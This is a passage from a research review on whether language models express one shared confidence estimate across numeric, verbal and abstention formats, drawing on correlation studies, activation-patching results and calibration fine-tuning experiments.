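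The model may also hold a single confidence estimate, while training improves only how it converts that estimate into a number. A model that wrote "95" whatever its estimate could learn to write "40" when the estimate is low, yet still write "high" every time it is asked for a word. A failure to transfer therefore doesn't rule out a single estimate, but better discrimination in an untrained format is good evidence for one. Better calibration is weaker evidence, because calibration also depends on the probability each word stands for.

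### The same questions in three formats

If a model expresses the same estimate in every format, its confidence in one should rise and fall with its confidence in another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested this by prompting five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) with questions about facts and mathematics. The models gave their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

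The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two formats put the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The study plan, fixed in advance, required a correlation of at least 0.60 to treat the formats as measures of the same thing.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 0–100 and five labels | +0.126 |
| 0–100 and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Five labels and answer-or-pass | +0.247 |

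The models' choices also contradict their stated confidence. For an answer with probability η of being right, the expected score for answering is η − 2(1 − η) = 3η − 2, which is positive whenever η is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should expect 0.7 points from answering and should never pass. The models stated 90 or more for 13,121 of 15,000 answers, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions.

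#### How crowding lowers a correlation

Nearly nine in ten of the numeric scores were 90 or higher, and this alone would weaken the correlations. Suppose two formats follow exactly the same estimate, but one of them gives the same top score to a share t of the answers. The tied answers all get the same average rank, which removes t³ of the variation in ranks. The correlation is then

ρ = √(1 − t³)

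With t = 0.875, the correlation is 0.57, below the study's minimum, even though the two formats never rank two answers in opposite orders. The real scores in the crowded range were not all identical, since a model can write 90, 95 or 100. But if the differences within that range are due to chance, the correlation falls further, to 1 − t³, or 0.33.

Crowding near 100 can't explain everything in the table. It doesn't affect the +0.247 correlation between the labels and the answer-or-pass choice, although the labels may have been crowded too (the 7B base model used essentially two of the five). Crowding also can't turn agreement between formats into a negative correlation.

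The low correlations could also come from a single estimate that is reported with random error in each format. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two formats is roughly the product of their correlations with the estimate, so a value of 0.126 requires each format to correlate with the estimate at only about 0.35. With three formats, however, the product of the three pairwise correlations should be positive, because each format's correlation with the estimate enters twice. The three values in the table have a negative product. The negative correlation is small, but its 95% interval, from −0.111 to −0.030, excludes zero.

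This is evidence against the simplest version of the single-estimate idea, but the correlations appear to pool all models and question sets. A model that writes "100" every time and passes often would lower the pooled correlation even if the formats agreed within every other model. Pooling did matter elsewhere in the study, where stated confidence and a probe's estimate correlated at 0.086 on the raw scores and at 0.83 after calibration within each set of questions, mostly because some sets were harder than others.

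### Ten labels and a 0–100 score

Larger models' confidence ratings agree more across formats. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) prompted four models to answer multiple-choice questions and then, in two separate requests, to rate their confidence in each answer. They gave one rating as an integer from 0 to 100 and the other as one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each shown with a probability range. Kumaran scored each label as the midpoint of its range, from 0.05 to 0.95.

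| Test | Model | ECE, labels | ECE, number | AUROC, labels | AUROC, number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.246 | 0.276 | 0.560 | 0.555 | 0.38 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.351 | 0.421 | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.587 | 0.606 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.268 | 0.176 | 0.557 | 0.629 | 0.36 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.087 | 0.318 | 0.597 | 0.507 | 0.03 |
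| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.316 | 0.418 | 0.637 | 0.502 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.408 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.46 |

In six of the eight rows, the correlation is between 0.36 and 0.51. The two exceptions are the Gemma models on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 wrote "100" in 292 of its 296 valid responses there. With that many ties, the formula above gives at most 0.20, however well the formats agree. Both Gemma models also failed to give a valid number for about 200 of the 500 questions, so their two formats cover partly different questions.

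Neither format is consistently better. The labels have the lower ECE in six rows and the higher AUROC in five. Part of their advantage in ECE arises because the top label counts as only 0.95, which helps overconfident models.

#### What the two formats share

Kumaran also recorded the probability that each model gave to the option it chose, which involves no written confidence. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, this probability correlated at 0.33 with the labels and at 0.51 with the numbers. If this probability were all that the two formats shared, they would correlate at about 0.33 × 0.51 = 0.17. They actually correlate at 0.51, and the correlation is also much higher than this calculation predicts in the other five rows with moderate correlations. The labels and numbers must therefore share some other signal.

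Kumaran proposes that both reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In a later request, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Its AUROC for the choice was higher by an average of 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and format, and the format had no significant effect on this difference.

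Confidence would predict a model's choices better than its correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. A model that abstains below a confidence threshold makes choices that follow its confidence exactly, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still sometimes wrong. To check for this, Kumaran removed the part of the labels that the option's probability could predict. The rest still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). The option's probability is only a proxy for the model's evidence, so the rest may still contain some evidence, but that evidence should then predict correctness at least a little.

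The formats overlap but are not interchangeable. When Kumaran used all three signals together to predict the choice, the labels added the most information in the two Gemma models, and the numbers did in GPT-4o and Qwen 3.

The signal shared by words and numbers may be a poor guide to correctness. Training on accurate confidence labels would have to make the percentages depend less on the model's readiness to commit and more on evidence about the answer. If this changes the shared signal, the words will improve too, but they will still depend on the old signal if the model learns to use better evidence only when it writes a percentage.

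### The state that both formats start from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence label, in that order. They computed the difference between the model's activations on high- and low-confidence answers, then added it to the activations at one position at a time.

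This intervention raised or lowered the stated confidence when applied at the line break just after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the confidence, its effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model evaluates its answer right after writing it and retrieves the result later, when it states its confidence.

They then replaced the activations at the line break after a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer to another question. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers caused much smaller changes, so the activations seem to encode confidence and not only the content of the answer.

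The line break had the same role when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label. Kumaran and colleagues traced the information's path most clearly with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they blocked attention from the last token to the line break, the digit changed in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to a neighbouring token. The same block had no effect with labels, and they suggest that the information took other routes through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in the longer prompt.

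A language model reads from left to right, so the same question and answer produce the same activations at the line break after the answer, whichever confidence format the prompt then requests. Those activations contain more than the probability of the answer's tokens. They explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%.

Labels and digits could draw on different parts of a shared state, so a shared state does not necessarily mean a single confidence estimate. A stricter test would check whether the direction that raises confidence labels also raises numerical confidence. The paper's main text does not describe such a test.

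These results suggest that if fine-tuning on percentages changes how the model evaluates its answer at the line break, the change will be available to every format. If fine-tuning changes only the later layers that turn this evaluation into digits, confidence expressed in words may not improve. Repeating the swap experiment before and after fine-tuning could distinguish these cases.

### Training on one task and testing on another

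In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used fine-tuning to test transfer between confidence formats, though not between numbers and words. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1-mini to state a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer, another to compare two questions and name the one it was more likely to get right, and a third to do both. The targets for both tasks came from agreement among ten sampled answers, and the training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA.

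The table shows the results on questions about common misconceptions, medicine and law, none of which came from the training datasets. "Right choices" is the fraction of pairs in which the model picked the question it answered correctly, counting only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Test | Score | Before | Numbers | Comparisons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
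| Misconceptions | AUROC of numbers | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| | ECE of numbers | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| | Right choices | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Medicine | AUROC of numbers | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| | ECE of numbers | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | Right choices | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Law | AUROC of numbers | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | ECE of numbers | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
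| | Right choices | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Training on comparisons did not improve the AUROC of the model's numeric confidence ratings on any of the three tests. Such training would probably have little effect on ECE, because the comparisons never include a number. But if both formats relied on a single estimate and training made it more accurate, AUROC should have improved.

Training on numbers did little for comparisons either, except on the medical questions, where right choices rose from 0.66 to 0.74, a statistically significant gain. Steyvers and colleagues nevertheless report no meaningful transfer. Their other measure, how often the model picks the question on which its sampled answers agree more, supports this conclusion because it did not rise on any of the three tests.

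They conclude that rating one answer and comparing two questions are separate routines. However, the tasks differ in timing as well as format. The model states its number after answering, but it chooses between the two questions before answering either, so the comparison can't use an evaluation of a finished answer. Percentages and words that both follow the answer are much more alike, and transfer between them could be better than these results suggest.

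#### Medical and legal questions

Training on numerical confidence labels improved the model's numerical confidence estimates on medical and legal questions. ECE fell significantly on both, but the gain in AUROC was significant only for medicine. The subjects were not entirely new to the model, because MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law. The same training made calibration worse on the questions about misconceptions, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

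#### Training on both tasks

The version trained on both tasks had the best AUROC for numbers on all three tests. Over the three tests combined, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.73 after training on numbers alone. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar gain, from 0.70 to 0.74, but joint training did not improve its comparisons. If the two skills were completely separate, there would be no reason for training on comparisons to help with numbers. But a model trained on both tasks presumably sees about twice as many examples, which could explain some of the gain. A control trained on numbers from twice as many questions would show how much of the gain comes from the extra examples.

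#### From percentages to words

ConfTuner provides the most direct evidence on words. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA on percentages alone, and its AUROC rose by 0.082 when it gave its confidence as percentages and by 0.079 when it used "low", "medium" and "high". The single-estimate view predicts such similar gains. Lin and colleagues also found that GPT-3's errors with words correlated highly with its errors with percentages, which fits this view.

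ConfTuner's result comes from one model, trained with a different loss from the cross-entropy used in ordinary SFT. ConfTuner's loss may improve the model's underlying estimate more than cross-entropy does, but no one has run the same transfer test on both methods.

### Why prompting is a poor guide to training

Early comparisons of numbers and words relied on prompting. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models, and concluded that numbers worked as well as words or better. The result depended partly on the values assigned to the words. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE was 0.201 when it gave a single guess and a number. When it gave a phrase instead, its ECE was 0.148 with phrase values taken from a survey of people, and 0.028 with values based on each phrase's accuracy on other questions. A simple correction to the numbers lowered their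 ECE to 0.084.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, compared confidence stated as numbers with confidence stated as phrases on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Numbers had the lower ECE on all four sets with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but phrases had the lower ECE on two of them with GPT-4-Turbo. The format could also change the answers. Baichuan2-13B got 45.9% of the MMLU questions right when it stated a number and 30.9% when it used a phrase.

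In Kumaran's more recent comparison, labels had the lower ECE in most cases. The best format for prompting therefore varies by model, even before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can reverse a ranking of confidence formats based on prompting, because it changes how the model uses each format. Training GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K raised the AUROC of its numerical confidence on that dataset from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.76. Prompting alone would not have shown how well the model could learn to use numbers. On MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, the gains were 0.16 and 0.08. In Kumaran's table, the AUROCs of labels and numbers differ by only 0.055 on average, so gains of this size in one format could outweigh a typical difference between formats.

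Results from prompting also depend on the instructions. Dai and Wang found that models report different confidence when the ends of the scale change. A fine-tuned model can instead learn what each label means from its training examples.

Low agreement between prompted formats is equally weak evidence of how well they will agree after training. If a model learns both formats from the same target probabilities, the formats will come to agree. If each format correlates with the targets at 0.8 and the errors are independent, the two formats will correlate at about 0.64, even if they hardly agreed before. Training on only one format, such as percentages, could instead reduce agreement, because the percentages would begin to follow accuracy while the words kept their old pattern.

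A direct test with ordinary SFT would need three copies of the same model: one left untrained, one trained on percentages, and one trained on words with the same answers and confidence targets. All three would then express their confidence in words on new questions. If AUROC were 0.55 for the untrained copy, 0.70 for the copy trained on words and 0.67 for the copy trained on percentages, training on percentages would have produced 80% of the gain from training on words (0.12 of 0.15).
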